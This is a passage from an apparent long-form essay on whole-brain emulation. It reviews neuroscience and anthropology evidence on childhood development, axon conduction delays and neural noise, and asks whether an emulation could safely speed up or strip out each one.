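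The timing fits well, but it is a correlation between averages. Part of it also comes from how the share is calculated. The share is the brain's energy use divided by the whole body's, so slow growth makes it larger by keeping the body's total small. A study that followed individual children could test the idea better by checking whether those whose brains use the most energy also grow the most slowly.

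*Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* (Schuppli, Forss and colleagues, 2016) compared 26 young orangutans in Borneo and Sumatra with their mothers. In Borneo, where the records were detailed enough to compare diets, the young ate much the same range of foods as their mothers by the time they stopped nursing. At both sites they could handle easy foods at adult speed soon afterwards. Difficult foods took several more years, but the young still mastered them before the age at which females first give birth. Females kept growing until that age, so growth is a better explanation than learning for when they start to reproduce. Learning may determine when the young stop nursing. In Sumatra, where the diet is more complex and includes foods that require tools, the young nurse for longer and reach adult speed two to three years later than in Borneo.

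Some researchers regard slow development as entirely a by-product. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* draws on regularities across mammals, in which the length of development follows from lifespan and final brain size. On this view, a long childhood needs no purpose of its own. But these regularities don't explain why larger brains take longer to mature, and one possible reason is that learning takes time.

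### Skills that take years to pay off

In 2000 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues proposed that childhood is an investment. Humans rely on rich foods that are hard to obtain, such as game and deeply buried tubers. Children spend years building the strength and knowledge to get these foods while adults feed them, and later produce more than they eat.

If this is right, people should take longer to master the harder foods. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) tested this prediction with published records of 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. The average 5-year-old brought in about 20 per cent as much as a 20-year-old, and the average 10-year-old about half. Children improved fastest at collecting fruit early on, but their returns from tubers and game were still rising steeply in adolescence.

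The same paper cites cases that do not fit well with the idea that a long childhood is a period for learning. One 6-year-old among the Hadza of Tanzania gathered 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day. Hadza children who had spent time at boarding school, and so had practised less, did no worse on an experimental foraging task than those who had not.

Hunting takes longest to master. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from 40 places. The average hunter's skill peaks at 33, but it reaches 89 per cent of its maximum by 18 and stays at or above that level until after 56. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, kill rates peak even later, at 39, according to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* People therefore keep learning to hunt long after childhood ends, so the time this learning takes can't by itself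 determine how long childhood lasts.

Children also get bigger and stronger as they learn, which makes it hard to tell how much of their improvement at foraging comes from knowledge. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* (Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues, 2023) measured height, grip strength and knowledge of local wildlife separately in young foragers on the island. The study detected no effect of knowledge on what they brought home. But only 31 of the 724 traps recorded caught anything, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The children also foraged in groups, where one child's knowledge could help everyone.

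The energy and learning accounts may both be right. In *A model for brain life history evolution*, simulated individuals divide their energy between brain, body and reproduction. They develop human-like life stages and large brains when getting food depends heavily on skill. Koster and colleagues describe a related model in which the brain grows before the body because this leaves more time to learn. Limited energy would then explain why the brain and body can't both grow early, and learning would explain why the brain grows first.

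### Childhood as protected exploration

Gopnik thinks children are better than adults at learning by exploration. Choosing an unknown option over a familiar one means giving up a reliable reward for information that might lead to a better one. It is usually better to explore first and use the results later. Simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for good solutions, works this way. It starts with large random changes, including some that make things worse, and gradually narrows to small improvements. The early randomness keeps it from settling on a solution that is better than its close neighbours but worse than a more distant one. In Gopnik's account, childhood corresponds to the random phase, and parents bear the consequences of the mistakes.

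Some of her evidence comes from a box that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Children and adults both first expect single blocks to work. After seeing that the box needed a combination, children were much more likely than adults to try combinations of new blocks. In another experiment, whether a block earned or lost points depended on both its colour and its pattern. Adults who lost points on a black striped block tended to avoid all black blocks, so they never found out that black spotted ones earned points. Preschoolers kept trying everything and learned the rule.

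More exploration doesn't always help. In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (2023), Giron, Ciranka and colleagues gave 281 people aged 5 to 55 a grid of 64 tiles with hidden rewards and 25 choices per round. Neighbouring tiles had similar rewards. The youngest children tried the most new tiles, but their average and best rewards were lower than those of older participants. Findings also conflict on whether younger children explore more widely. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites work in which older children explored more broadly and younger ones tended to repeat themselves.

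Children's advantage may therefore be limited to problems where the obvious assumption is wrong. That assumption was right on Giron and colleagues' grid, where good tiles lay near other good tiles. Children might also do well on Gopnik's tasks because they have had less time to form assumptions, in which case a brain that matured quickly could start with equally few. However, some animal evidence that Gopnik cites suggests a difference in the brain itself. Juvenile monkeys' brains change in response to a pattern of sounds or touches whether or not it matters to the animal's goals, while older monkeys' brains change only if it does.

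### Helpless infants and the adults who raise them

In *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, Piantadosi and Kidd (2016) propose that infants' helplessness made adults intelligent. Babies with larger brains have to be born earlier, so they are more helpless and need more intelligent parents. More intelligent parents have larger brains, and so do their children, who must be born even earlier.

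In their model, a newborn survives to maturity with probability

*P* = *e*<sup>−*Mγ*/*I*</sup>,

where *M* is the time it takes to mature, *I* is the parents' intelligence and *γ* sets the general level of danger. If half of all newborns survive, doubling *I* raises the proportion to 71 per cent. In simulations, populations that started with large enough brains and early enough births evolved ever larger brains and earlier births. The others tended towards smaller brains and later births.

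Piantadosi and Kidd tested the idea by comparing groups of primates. Those that wean their young later score higher on tests of intelligence (a rank correlation of 0.62), and the relationship largely held when the researchers controlled for other traits, including brain size. But weaning age is a poor measure of helplessness. Human infants stop nursing years before orangutans, although they are no less helpless at birth. Orangutans may nurse for so long because their diet is hard to learn, which would support the learning account instead. The model also requires large-brained babies to be born much earlier, but human pregnancy isn't unusually short. Piantadosi and Kidd call the theory tentative.

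A link between adult brain size and the survival of the young doesn't depend on early birth. Song and van Schaik (2025) found in *Slowly but Surely* that, among 18 primate species, the young of larger-brained species survived better, even in their first year. They attribute this partly to parental protection.

In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue that shared childcare came before both large brains and very helpless infants. Larger-brained primates mature more slowly and have fewer young. By one estimate, a primate species whose mothers got no help would die out if its brain grew beyond about 665 cubic centimetres, and women's brains average 1,213. When other people helped feed and carry children, mothers could wean earlier and have the next baby sooner. Fossil teeth suggest that the age of weaning did fall before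 brains became large.

This explains how our ancestors could sustain slow development, but not whether children benefited from it. The limit comes from extrapolating a trend across species, so the exact figure is uncertain. The limit would not apply to emulations, because their numbers don't depend on birth rates.

### Slow maturation and sensitive periods

The human brain reaches roughly adult volume at about age 6, but its connections take longer to mature. According to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, synapse density peaks at 2 to 3 years and then falls as the brain prunes synapses. Myelination continues at a high rate until about age 10. Gopnik describes pruning as trading flexibility for efficiency and control.

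Limited energy explains the brain's slow development less well than it explains the body's slow growth. A child's brain maintains many synapses that it will later lose, at the age when its share of the body's resting energy peaks at two-thirds. Pruning them sooner would have saved energy. But building the same brain in fewer years might have raised that peak, so scarce food could have favoured either a faster or a slower schedule.

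Evidence from marmosets makes it less likely that slow maturation is just a by-product of brain size. These small monkeys share childcare, as humans do, and Burkart and colleagues report that marmoset brains, like ours, keep developing into adulthood. In both species, the young start to help others while their brains are still changing. This early practice might shape how cooperative they become as adults, though a similarity between two species is only suggestive.

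During a *sensitive period*, a particular kind of experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect on the brain. If one eye of a kitten stays closed during the sensitive period for vision, the other eye takes over much of the visual cortex. Other learning depends much less on timing. For example, children with siblings learn to understand what other people are thinking sooner, but children without siblings can still learn it later.

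Experience that arrives too early doesn't seem to help. Burkart and colleagues cite a study of 1.2 million Danish children, which included intelligence tests of 227,403 men at age 18. The earlier in pregnancy the men had been born, the lower they scored, even after controlling for parents' education and shared family factors. The study can't isolate the effect of early sights and sounds, because premature babies also lose weeks in the womb. But its result fits with hospital practice, where the premature babies whom staff shield from light and noise have the best prospects.

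Children born with cataracts are a similar case. When they begin to see after surgery, their vision is sharper than a normal newborn's, and they later have trouble recognising how the parts of a face fit together. Burkart and colleagues attribute this trouble to the early sharpness, but the children also saw poorly before the operation, which could have caused it instead.

If a sensitive period closed early, circuits would stay as experience had shaped them by then, as happens in the kitten's visual cortex. The evidence about closing late is less direct. Young children are impulsive and bad at planning, which suggests that staying flexible for longer would delay self-control. But Gopnik also cites experiments in which interfering with frontal control areas led adults to produce a wider range of ideas, so the delay might have benefits.

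### An adult copy and an emulated infant

An emulation copied from an adult has already had its childhood, so changing how fast children grow would not help it. Its owner might still want to reopen a sensitive period, for instance to learn the sounds of a new language as easily as a child does. The cost premise has some support, since maintaining extra synapses takes energy. The gain premise is plausible, because younger learners are better at picking up new distinctions between sounds. The independence premise is the weakest, because an adult's synapses hold decades of memories and skills, and making the synapses easier to change could also make those memories and skills easier to lose. Testing the change on a copy, and only in the circuits that process speech sounds, would put less at risk.

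For an emulation grown from an infant's brain, the case for speeding up bodily growth is much stronger than the case for speeding up brain maturation. A simulated body doesn't compete with the brain for food, so it could grow faster without depriving the brain of energy. But children learn to move in the body they have, and adults treat a large child differently from a small one, so faster growth could still affect development. Speeding up brain maturation is harder to justify because the learning accounts give reasons to think that energy may not have set its pace, and that other things may depend on that pace.

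Running a childhood faster is different from shortening it. The table compares three ways of reducing a 20-year childhood.

| Change | Calendar time | Childhood as the child lives it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the child, carers and surroundings ten times faster | 2 years | 20 years of ordinary experience |
| Run only the child ten times faster | 2 years | 20 years containing 2 years of outside events |
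| Make the brain mature four times faster | 5 years | 5 years of ordinary experience |

Running an emulated child and everything around it faster preserves the order and amount of experience, so it avoids most of the risks of changing development. But the carers would have to be emulations too. If the child ran ten times faster than its parents, a word that took them half a second to say would seem to the child to last five seconds, and the child would probably not learn to speak normally.

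Running a childhood ten times faster takes about the same total computation as running it at normal speed. Making the brain mature four times faster would save roughly three-quarters of that computation, and an operator might do this to save money. But the child would then have an adult's brain after only five years of experience. In the foraging societies that Pretelli and colleagues studied, five years is enough to learn to gather some fruit but far too little to learn to hunt.

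## Signal delays and wiring: a limit or part of the code

An engineer could run a whole emulation faster or shorten only its conduction delays, the milliseconds that spikes take to travel along axons. Some circuits depend on these delays, even though they look like a handicap imposed by the skull.

### What sets the speed of a spike

A bare axon regenerates the spike all along its membrane, while an axon covered in fatty myelin does so only at gaps in the covering. In thicker axons, the gaps are further apart and the current spreads further. According to *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons*, a spike's speed is therefore nearly proportional to diameter in myelinated axons, but only to the square root of diameter in bare ones.

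*Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves* fits both rules to models of nerve fibres. If *v* is the speed in metres per second and *d* the diameter in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), then approximately

*v* = 4.3*d* with myelin, and *v* = 0.47√*d* without it.

In an axon 1 micrometre wide, myelin makes the spike travel about nine times faster. The speed gain of about 40 per cent from doubling an axon's width applies only to bare axons, while doubling the width of a myelinated one doubles its speed. The square-root rule for bare axons may not hold for the thinnest ones. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* cites evidence that speed is proportional to diameter in very fine bare vertebrate axons.

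Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues measured about 400,000 myelinated fibres from five human brains (*Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, 2025). In the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, the median axon was 0.76 micrometres wide inside its sheath, and they estimated that signals typically travel at 3.4 metres per second. Shorter fibres between neighbouring areas were thinner and slower. A signal would take about 15 milliseconds to travel the 4 centimetres from the motor cortex to the area that handles touch, compared with about 1 millisecond to cross a synapse.

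The longest fibres within a hemisphere run about 15 centimetres. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) reports that the thickest axon found in three human brains was 9 micrometres wide. The following delays over 15 centimetres are scaled from Ruthig and colleagues' estimate, assuming that speed rises in proportion to diameter.

| Axon diameter (micrometres) | Speed (metres per second) | Delay (milliseconds) | Relative space taken up |
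|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 3.4 | 44 | 1 |
| 1.52 | 6.8 | 22 | 4 |
| 9 | 40 | 3.7 | 140 |

### Why thicker axons would not fit

Long-range axons fill 44 per cent of the volume of the human cortex, according to Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*. If all of them became thicker, the cortex would have to grow, which would make the axons longer, and longer axons would need still more room. Suppose that the number of axons and the volume of everything else stay the same. If every long-range axon becomes *k* times as thick, distances grow by a factor *L*, where

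*L*³ = 0.56 + 0.44*k*²*L*,

and the delay becomes *L*/*k* of what it was. Doubling the thickness gives *L* = 1.46, so the cortex would need 3.1 times its present volume and delays would fall by only 27 per cent. Tripling it would require 8.7 times the volume and reduce delays by 31 per cent. However thick the axons became, delays could never fall by more than about a third.

Thickening only a few axons is much more practical, and brains seem to do this where an animal most needs speed. Liewald and colleagues found that most axons in the long-distance tracts were less than 1 micrometre wide, and a few were much thicker. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger* reports that in the monkey corpus callosum, the thick axons come from areas that handle movement, touch and vision, while axons from the frontal, parietal and temporal association areas are thinner.

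Brains also keep delays short by placing connected neurons close together. The neurons of the worm *C. elegans* lie in 11 clusters, and an exhaustive search cited by Laughlin and Sejnowski found that no other arrangement of the clusters would use less wiring. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of human cortex have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, compared with about one in a million for distant neurons.

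Axons and dendrites fill about 60 per cent of the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local circuits. At that proportion, local delays are about as short as they can be, because thinner wiring would conduct more slowly and thicker wiring would push the cells apart. Noise also stops axons from becoming much thinner than 0.1 micrometres. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* similarly explains that long axons form a separate layer, the white matter, because running them through the grey matter would lengthen the local connections.

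All this strongly supports the cost premise for long-distance delays, since a shortage of space kept most long axons thin.

### Specialised hemispheres as a way around delay

Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, proposed that delay explains why the two hemispheres do different jobs. They calculated that an average myelinated fibre between the human temporal lobes takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. Some computations need signals to go back and forth until the network settles on an answer, and ten round trips would take at least half a second. A brain can avoid this delay by keeping all the circuits for such a task in one hemisphere, so larger brains should be more specialised. Ringo and colleagues predicted strong specialisation in elephants and whales.

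*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared primates whose brains span a 350-fold range of sizes and found that larger brains have longer communication paths and greater differences in wiring between the two hemispheres. That fits the prediction, but different wiring doesn't establish a different division of labour. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* notes that there is still no comprehensive comparison of what the hemispheres do across primates.

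Handedness gives mixed support. According to *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, about 90 per cent of people are right-handed, whereas cats, dogs, rats and mice have no preferred side as a species, and individual animals are more likely than people to lack a clear preference. But few marmosets lack a preference, even though their brains are smaller than those of cats.

Even if Ringo and colleagues are right, faster connections would not undo specialisation in an adult emulation. Language circuits that developed mainly in the left hemisphere would still be there after an engineer cut the signal delay between hemispheres to 1 millisecond. Faster connections could help only with tasks that already involve both hemispheres.

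Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes a study of 29 people by Edward Bullmore and colleagues, in which those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. This is modest evidence that faster communication is useful. But the group was small, and each person's brain had developed with its own delays, so we can't infer from the correlation what would happen if those delays suddenly became shorter.

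### Circuits that use delay

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested a circuit that could work out the sound's direction from this difference, and Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi later found such a circuit in the barn owl. Axons carrying signals from the two ears enter a row of cells from opposite ends, so the delays from the left and right ears differ from cell to cell. Each cell fires most when the two signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the most active cell is the one whose signal from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer to arrive than its signal from the right.

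The position of the most active cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound. If an engineer set all these delays to zero, every cell would respond most to sounds from straight ahead, and the owl could no longer use the row to find a mouse. These delays are part of the computation, so free space would be no reason to shorten them. Researchers disagree about how far mammals use this arrangement.

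For the cortex, the case rests largely on models. Izhikevich (2006), in *Polychronization*, notes that delays between cortical neurons in mammals range from 0.1 to 44 milliseconds, yet the delay between any one pair is reproducible to within a fraction of a millisecond. He simulated 1,000 neurons with fixed, random delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds. A synapse grew stronger if its signal arrived shortly before the receiving neuron fired, and weaker if it arrived shortly after.

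This rule strengthened sets of connections whose delays happened to make spikes sent at different times arrive together. Over 24 hours of simulated time, the network developed more than 5,000 groups of neurons, each wired to fire in a particular sequence. The average group had 25 members, and the average neuron belonged to 131 groups. In a toy network of five neurons, carefully chosen delays allowed 14 such groups, while equal delays would have allowed only one repeating pattern.

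Izhikevich then stimulated 40 of the neurons every second for 20 minutes, either in order or in reverse. Twenty-five new groups formed, 15 for the forward pattern and 10 for the reverse. Since both patterns used the same 40 neurons, the network could distinguish them only by timing.

He suggests that such groups store memories, but this remains a hypothesis. Less than 4 per cent of the spikes in his unstimulated network were part of a group's activity. He could find the groups only because he knew every connection and delay, which makes the idea hard to test in a living brain.

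A wide range of delays might be useful for speech. The sounds "b" and "p" differ mainly in how soon the voice starts, and Robert Miller, a co-author of Liewald and colleagues, proposed that neurons tell such sounds apart by combining signals with different delays. He also predicted slower axons in the left hemisphere, which usually handles language. Liewald and colleagues did find thinner axons on the left in one tract of one brain, but the other two brains showed no significant difference.

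Because myelination responds to neural activity, experience can also change delays. Queant, Rançon and colleagues (2025), in *DelRec*, take this as a sign that the brain keeps optimising its timing. But myelin would also change with practice if the brain were only speeding up its busiest routes.

### What happens when the delays go

Suppose neuron A fires at 0 milliseconds and neuron B at 8 milliseconds. A's signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a third neuron and B's takes 2, so both arrive at 10 milliseconds. Each signal raises the third neuron's voltage by 6 millivolts, and the neuron fires if the total rise reaches 10 millivolts. Together they raise it by 12 millivolts, and the neuron fires at 11 milliseconds.

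If an engineer deletes both delays, the signals arrive at 0 and 8 milliseconds. The effect of a signal fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, falling to 37 per cent of its size in that time. When B's signal arrives, only 6*e*<sup>−8/5</sup> = 1.2 millivolts of A's effect remain. The total is 7.2 millivolts, and the neuron does not fire.

The neuron would also start responding to the wrong pattern. When A and B fire at the same moment, the delays make their signals arrive 8 milliseconds apart, so they have no effect. Without the delays, the signals would arrive together and the neuron would fire.

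Changing the delays also disrupts learning. In Izhikevich's model, a signal that arrives *t* milliseconds before the neuron fires strengthens the synapse by 0.1*e*<sup>−*t*/20</sup>, and one that arrives *t* milliseconds afterwards weakens it by 0.12*e*<sup>−*t*/20</sup>. With the original delays, A's and B's signals both arrive 1 millisecond before the neuron fires, so each synapse gains 0.095.

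Another input could make the neuron fire by itself. Its signal leaves the source at 1 millisecond and, with a 10-millisecond delay, used to arrive at 11, when the neuron was firing anyway. Without the delay, it makes the neuron fire at about 2 milliseconds. B's signal arrives at 8, 6 milliseconds too late, so B's synapse loses 0.089. Each repetition of a familiar event would then weaken a connection that it used to strengthen.

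### Artificial networks that learn their delays

Researchers can test how much delays contribute by training networks of simplified spiking neurons with and without them. Queant and colleagues did this for two tasks that involve movement, and *Combining Convolution and Delay Learning in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same test for two that involve speech. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

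| Task | All delays one time step | Longer fixed delays | Learned delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation from a sequence of actions | 56.5 | 82.7 | 85.7 |
| Recognising activities from body sensors | 77.3 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Recognising spoken digits | 86.3 | 88.2 | 91.5 |
| Recognising spoken commands | 75.1 | 77.7 | 78.6 |

The localisation task has only two answers, so the accuracy of the network with minimal delays was little better than guessing. In the movement tasks, the fixed delays were random and differed between neurons, and they produced most of the improvement. In the speech tasks, every neuron had the same fixed delay, close to the average of the learned ones. Learning the delays helped most with spoken digits, where it raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points over fixed delays.

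Delays can also partly replace extra synapses. *Extending Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity to Learning Synaptic Delays* (2025) found signs that, under some conditions, a network with trainable delays has more capacity than one with twice as many adjustable connections and no delays.

Some of the improvement may come from the training method. The usual method passes error signals backwards through time, step by step. Queant and colleagues found that these signals faded after about 50 steps in a network without longer delays. Delays act as shortcuts that carry the signals further back. Brains probably don't learn this way, so the table may overstate how much delays help them.

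Another test by Queant and colleagues bears directly on the independence premise. They shuffled the delays among the neurons of one layer in trained networks, keeping every connection strength the same. The overall mix of delays did not change, but accuracy fell substantially when they shuffled the delays in either of the first two layers. It fell even in networks whose delays were random and never trained, because the connection strengths had adapted to those delays. Shuffling the delays in the third layer reduced accuracy by less than about 2 per cent, so not every part of a network depends on its delays.

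A person's synapses have had decades to adapt in the same way, even to delays that arose only because the skull was full.

### Three ways to speed up an emulation

An engineer could run the whole emulation faster, shorten all its conduction delays by the same factor, or remove the delay from selected paths. The table shows how each change would affect neurons A and B and a 40-hertz rhythm, in which activity rises and falls 40 times a second. Suppose the rhythm comes from two groups of neurons that take turns to activate and inhibit each other. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel between the groups, and each group takes 7.5 milliseconds to respond, so a full cycle lasts 2 × (5 + 7.5) = 25 milliseconds.

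| Change | Gap between the arrival of A's and B's signals | Rhythm | Outside world at ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything ten times faster | None | 40 hertz by the emulation's clock, 400 by ours | Seems ten times slower |
| Halve every conduction delay | 4 milliseconds | 50 hertz | Seems about the same |
| Delete only A's delay | 10 milliseconds | 40 hertz, unless A's path is part of the loop | Seems about the same |

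Running everything faster preserves the relative timing inside the brain, so the independence premise holds there. Difficulties arise when the brain interacts with a body or a world that still runs at ordinary speed. If the signal that a robot hand has touched a cup takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, the delay seems like half a second to an emulation running ten times faster, and the hand may have crushed the cup by then.

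Hearing would suffer as well. A sound from one side reaches a person's far ear up to about 0.7 milliseconds after the near one. The emulation running ten times faster would experience this delay as about 7 milliseconds, far longer than any its brain had learned to interpret, and would hear every voice more than three octaves too low. A simulated body and surroundings that run at the same speed as the brain would avoid both problems.

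Halving every conduction delay changes the differences in arrival time that neurons respond to, even though a path that was five times slower than another stays five times slower. A's signal now arrives at 5 milliseconds and B's at 9, so the voltage rises by only 8.7 millivolts and the receiving neuron stays silent. The rhythm speeds up only to 50 hertz, not 80, because the neurons take as long to respond as before. Other circuits tuned to a burst of activity every 25 milliseconds would now get one every 20.

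Mammals' brain rhythms have similar frequencies regardless of brain size, and *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* attributes this partly to thicker, better-insulated axons that make up for the longer distances in larger brains. If evolution used space and energy to preserve those frequencies, they probably matter, but they might also stay constant because neurons respond at similar speeds in all mammals.

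Removing only some delays limits the damage to the neurons that receive the altered signals. The connections between the hemispheres are a natural candidate, because their delays are long and add up over repeated exchanges. But the receiving neurons combine signals from the other hemisphere with local ones, and a signal that arrives 24 milliseconds early could fail to coincide with the local signal it normally combines with. An engineer could shorten the delay in small steps and let the synapses readjust after each one, though the readjustment might overwrite some of what they store.

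Normal-looking activity would be poor evidence that the person's memories had survived. When Izhikevich doubled or halved other settings in his network, such as the maximum strength of a synapse, the neurons soon returned to firing 2 to 7 times a second. Yet even an undisturbed network had more than 5,000 groups at any one time, and only 471 lasted the full 24 hours. After any change to the delays, an engineer would need to check what the emulation remembers as well as how its neurons fire.

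## Neural noise: a defect of small components or a useful ingredient

A neuron seldom responds to the same sight or sound exactly the same way twice. Neural noise is the part of this variation that the stimulus does not explain. A digital brain could leave it out, because a simulated part can behave identically every time. Whether an engineer should remove the noise depends on where it comes from and whether other parts of the brain use it.

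### Where the variation comes from

Ion channels open and close at random because heat keeps jostling them, and an electrical signal only changes the odds that a channel is open. *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function* (Betancourt, 2026) suggests that these fluctuations ultimately limit what neurons can compute. Synapses add more noise. A spike that reaches a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell, and when it does release some, the size of the effect varies.

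A network's activity can also vary without any random parts. If the activity is chaotic, tiny differences grow quickly, so two runs that start almost identically soon diverge. An experimenter would record this as noise, although each spike follows strictly from earlier ones. A few circuits, the best known of which is in songbirds, also seem to have evolved to make behaviour variable.

An emulation would use random numbers to reproduce random channel openings and failed transmitter releases, so an engineer could leave them out. Chaos would remain, because it comes from the wiring and from the way neurons respond. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) argues that chaos already adds so much noise to neural circuits that unreliable synapses may do little further harm.

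### Channel noise and the thinnest axon

Small parts are noisy because they contain few channels. If *N* channels are each open with probability *p*, the typical fluctuation in their combined current, as a fraction of its average, is

√((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)).

In *Channel noise in neurons*, White, Rubinstein and Kay derive how fluctuations in current depend on the number of ion channels. When each channel is open a tenth of the time, the current through 10,000 channels fluctuates by about 3 per cent, and the current through 100 channels by 30 per cent.

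A thin axon also has a high electrical resistance, so the current through each channel changes the axon's voltage more. In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin modelled the effect of shrinking axons. *Axon size matters* reports that the rate at which an axon fires by itself rises exponentially as it gets thinner. Below about 0.1 micrometres, single channels set off so many false spikes that the axon is useless for communication, and the thinnest axons found in animals are about this wide. Castelvecchi points out in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that thinner axons would have saved space and energy. Noise therefore seems to have stopped evolution from shrinking them further.

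Axons just above the limit work, but not perfectly. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, sent the same input 60 times down a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide. Fewer than 1 per cent of spikes failed to arrive, but the variation in their timing grew from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres, and each spike lost about a quarter of its information. The axon also fired about once a second without any input. That is more than Lennie's estimate of an average cortical neuron's total firing rate, so real cortical axons, whose local branches average 0.3 micrometres wide, must fire without input much less often than this model.

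None of these effects occurred when the researchers replaced the random channels with ones that followed their average behaviour. An emulation could do the same and get more precise spike timing without extra computation. This looks fairly safe, because a neuron that tolerates spikes arriving half a millisecond early or late can presumably handle spikes that arrive on time.

### Why synapses fail so often

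At a typical synapse in the brain, a spike releases neurotransmitter between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and probably nearer to 20 in a living animal. Evolution has also produced reliable connections. Rusakov and colleagues cite the junction between nerve and muscle and the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the hearing pathway, both of which combine many unreliable release sites. So there must be some reason most synapses are not built this way.

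Saving energy is the best-supported reason. A synapse holds *n* packets of neurotransmitter, called vesicles. A spike releases each vesicle with probability *p*, and each one released has an effect of size *q*, so the average response is *npq* and its variance is *np*(1 − *p*)*q*². A synapse can therefore keep the same average response and become more precise by having more, smaller vesicles or by releasing them more reliably. Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, worked out how the energy used by four processes would rise with precision. Their formulas imply that halving the standard deviation of the response would increase the energy used by each process as follows.

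| Process | Energy needed, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Pumping out the calcium that triggers release | 1.4 times |
| Maintaining the vesicles' membranes | 1.6 times |
| Maintaining the protein filaments that hold the vesicles | 2.5 times |
| Transporting vesicles to the release sites | 4 times |

*Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, 2026) analysed five sets of recordings from synapses before and after they changed strength, to find out which processes matter most. In the best-fitting model, a synapse uses a large amount of energy on calcium and a smaller amount on each vesicle. Precision (one divided by the variance) in that model rises with the fifth power of the energy budget, so doubling the budget makes a synapse 32 times as precise. The model also predicted the synapses' variability after the change better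 than two simpler rules did. But the researchers inferred each synapse's budget from its responses and did not measure its energy use.

If precision takes so few resources, perhaps synapses remain imprecise because the receiving neuron has little use for more. A neuron gets about 1,000 inputs, and Rusakov and colleagues estimate that these carry about 1,000 times as much information as its own spikes can pass on. Most of the information is lost anyway, so making every input reliable would waste neurotransmitter. They also cite calculations by Levy and Baxter in which a release probability between 0.2 and 0.8 conveys the most information per release. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) similarly finds that the information conveyed per vesicle can rise as failures become more common.

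Experiments on the visual pathway support the energy explanation, although they changed the strength of synapses rather than how often they fail. Researchers used electronics to mimic stronger or weaker input from the eye to neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* reports that a stronger synapse could transmit four times as much information. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* explains that the natural strength gave the most information per unit of energy. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* describes the same result for the next connection, from thalamus to cortex. Even with unlimited energy, an engineer could not strengthen these synapses indefinitely, because very large inputs disabled the sodium channels in about 30 per cent of the thalamic cells and their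 firing rate fell.

### Noise that lifts a weak signal over the threshold

Noise can help a neuron detect a signal that is too weak to make it fire on its own, an effect called *stochastic resonance*. Suppose a signal raises a neuron's voltage by 8 millivolts, and random fluctuations with the standard deviation shown below add to or subtract from this.

| Threshold (millivolts) | Noise (millivolts) | Fires when the signal is present | Fires when it is absent |
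|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 16% | almost never |
| 10 | 5 | 34% | 2% |
| 10 | 20 | 46% | 31% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 79% | 21% |

With a threshold of 10, the neuron never detects the signal without noise, and a moderate amount of noise works best. But lowering the threshold to 4 works much better than adding noise, which then only causes mistakes. Rusakov and colleagues found the same in a detailed model of a neuron with 50 active synapses. Adding some noise made the cell spike fairly reliably where it had rarely spiked before, and making the cell more excitable worked even better.

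They conclude that a neuron with a perfectly adjusted threshold would work best without noise. But learning keeps changing the strength of a neuron's inputs, so its threshold may never be exactly right, and noise ensures that some signals still get through. Unlike adjusting the threshold, noise also makes a neuron's firing rate rise more gradually with its input, which lets it respond to a wider range of inputs.

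In experiments, added noise has helped paddlefish detect their prey's electrical signals and helped people keep their balance. These results show that noise can be useful to an animal, but they do not show that evolution set the brain's own noise at a useful level.

### Variability for trial and error

A young zebra finch learns to sing by babbling and gradually matching its memory of an adult's song. As it practices, a forebrain area called LMAN sends irregular signals to the area that controls its singing muscles. When Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee temporarily silenced LMAN in young finches in 2005, the birds' songs immediately became much less variable. If a young bird loses LMAN permanently, its song stops improving and settles into a poor version, but an adult can sing its finished song without LMAN.

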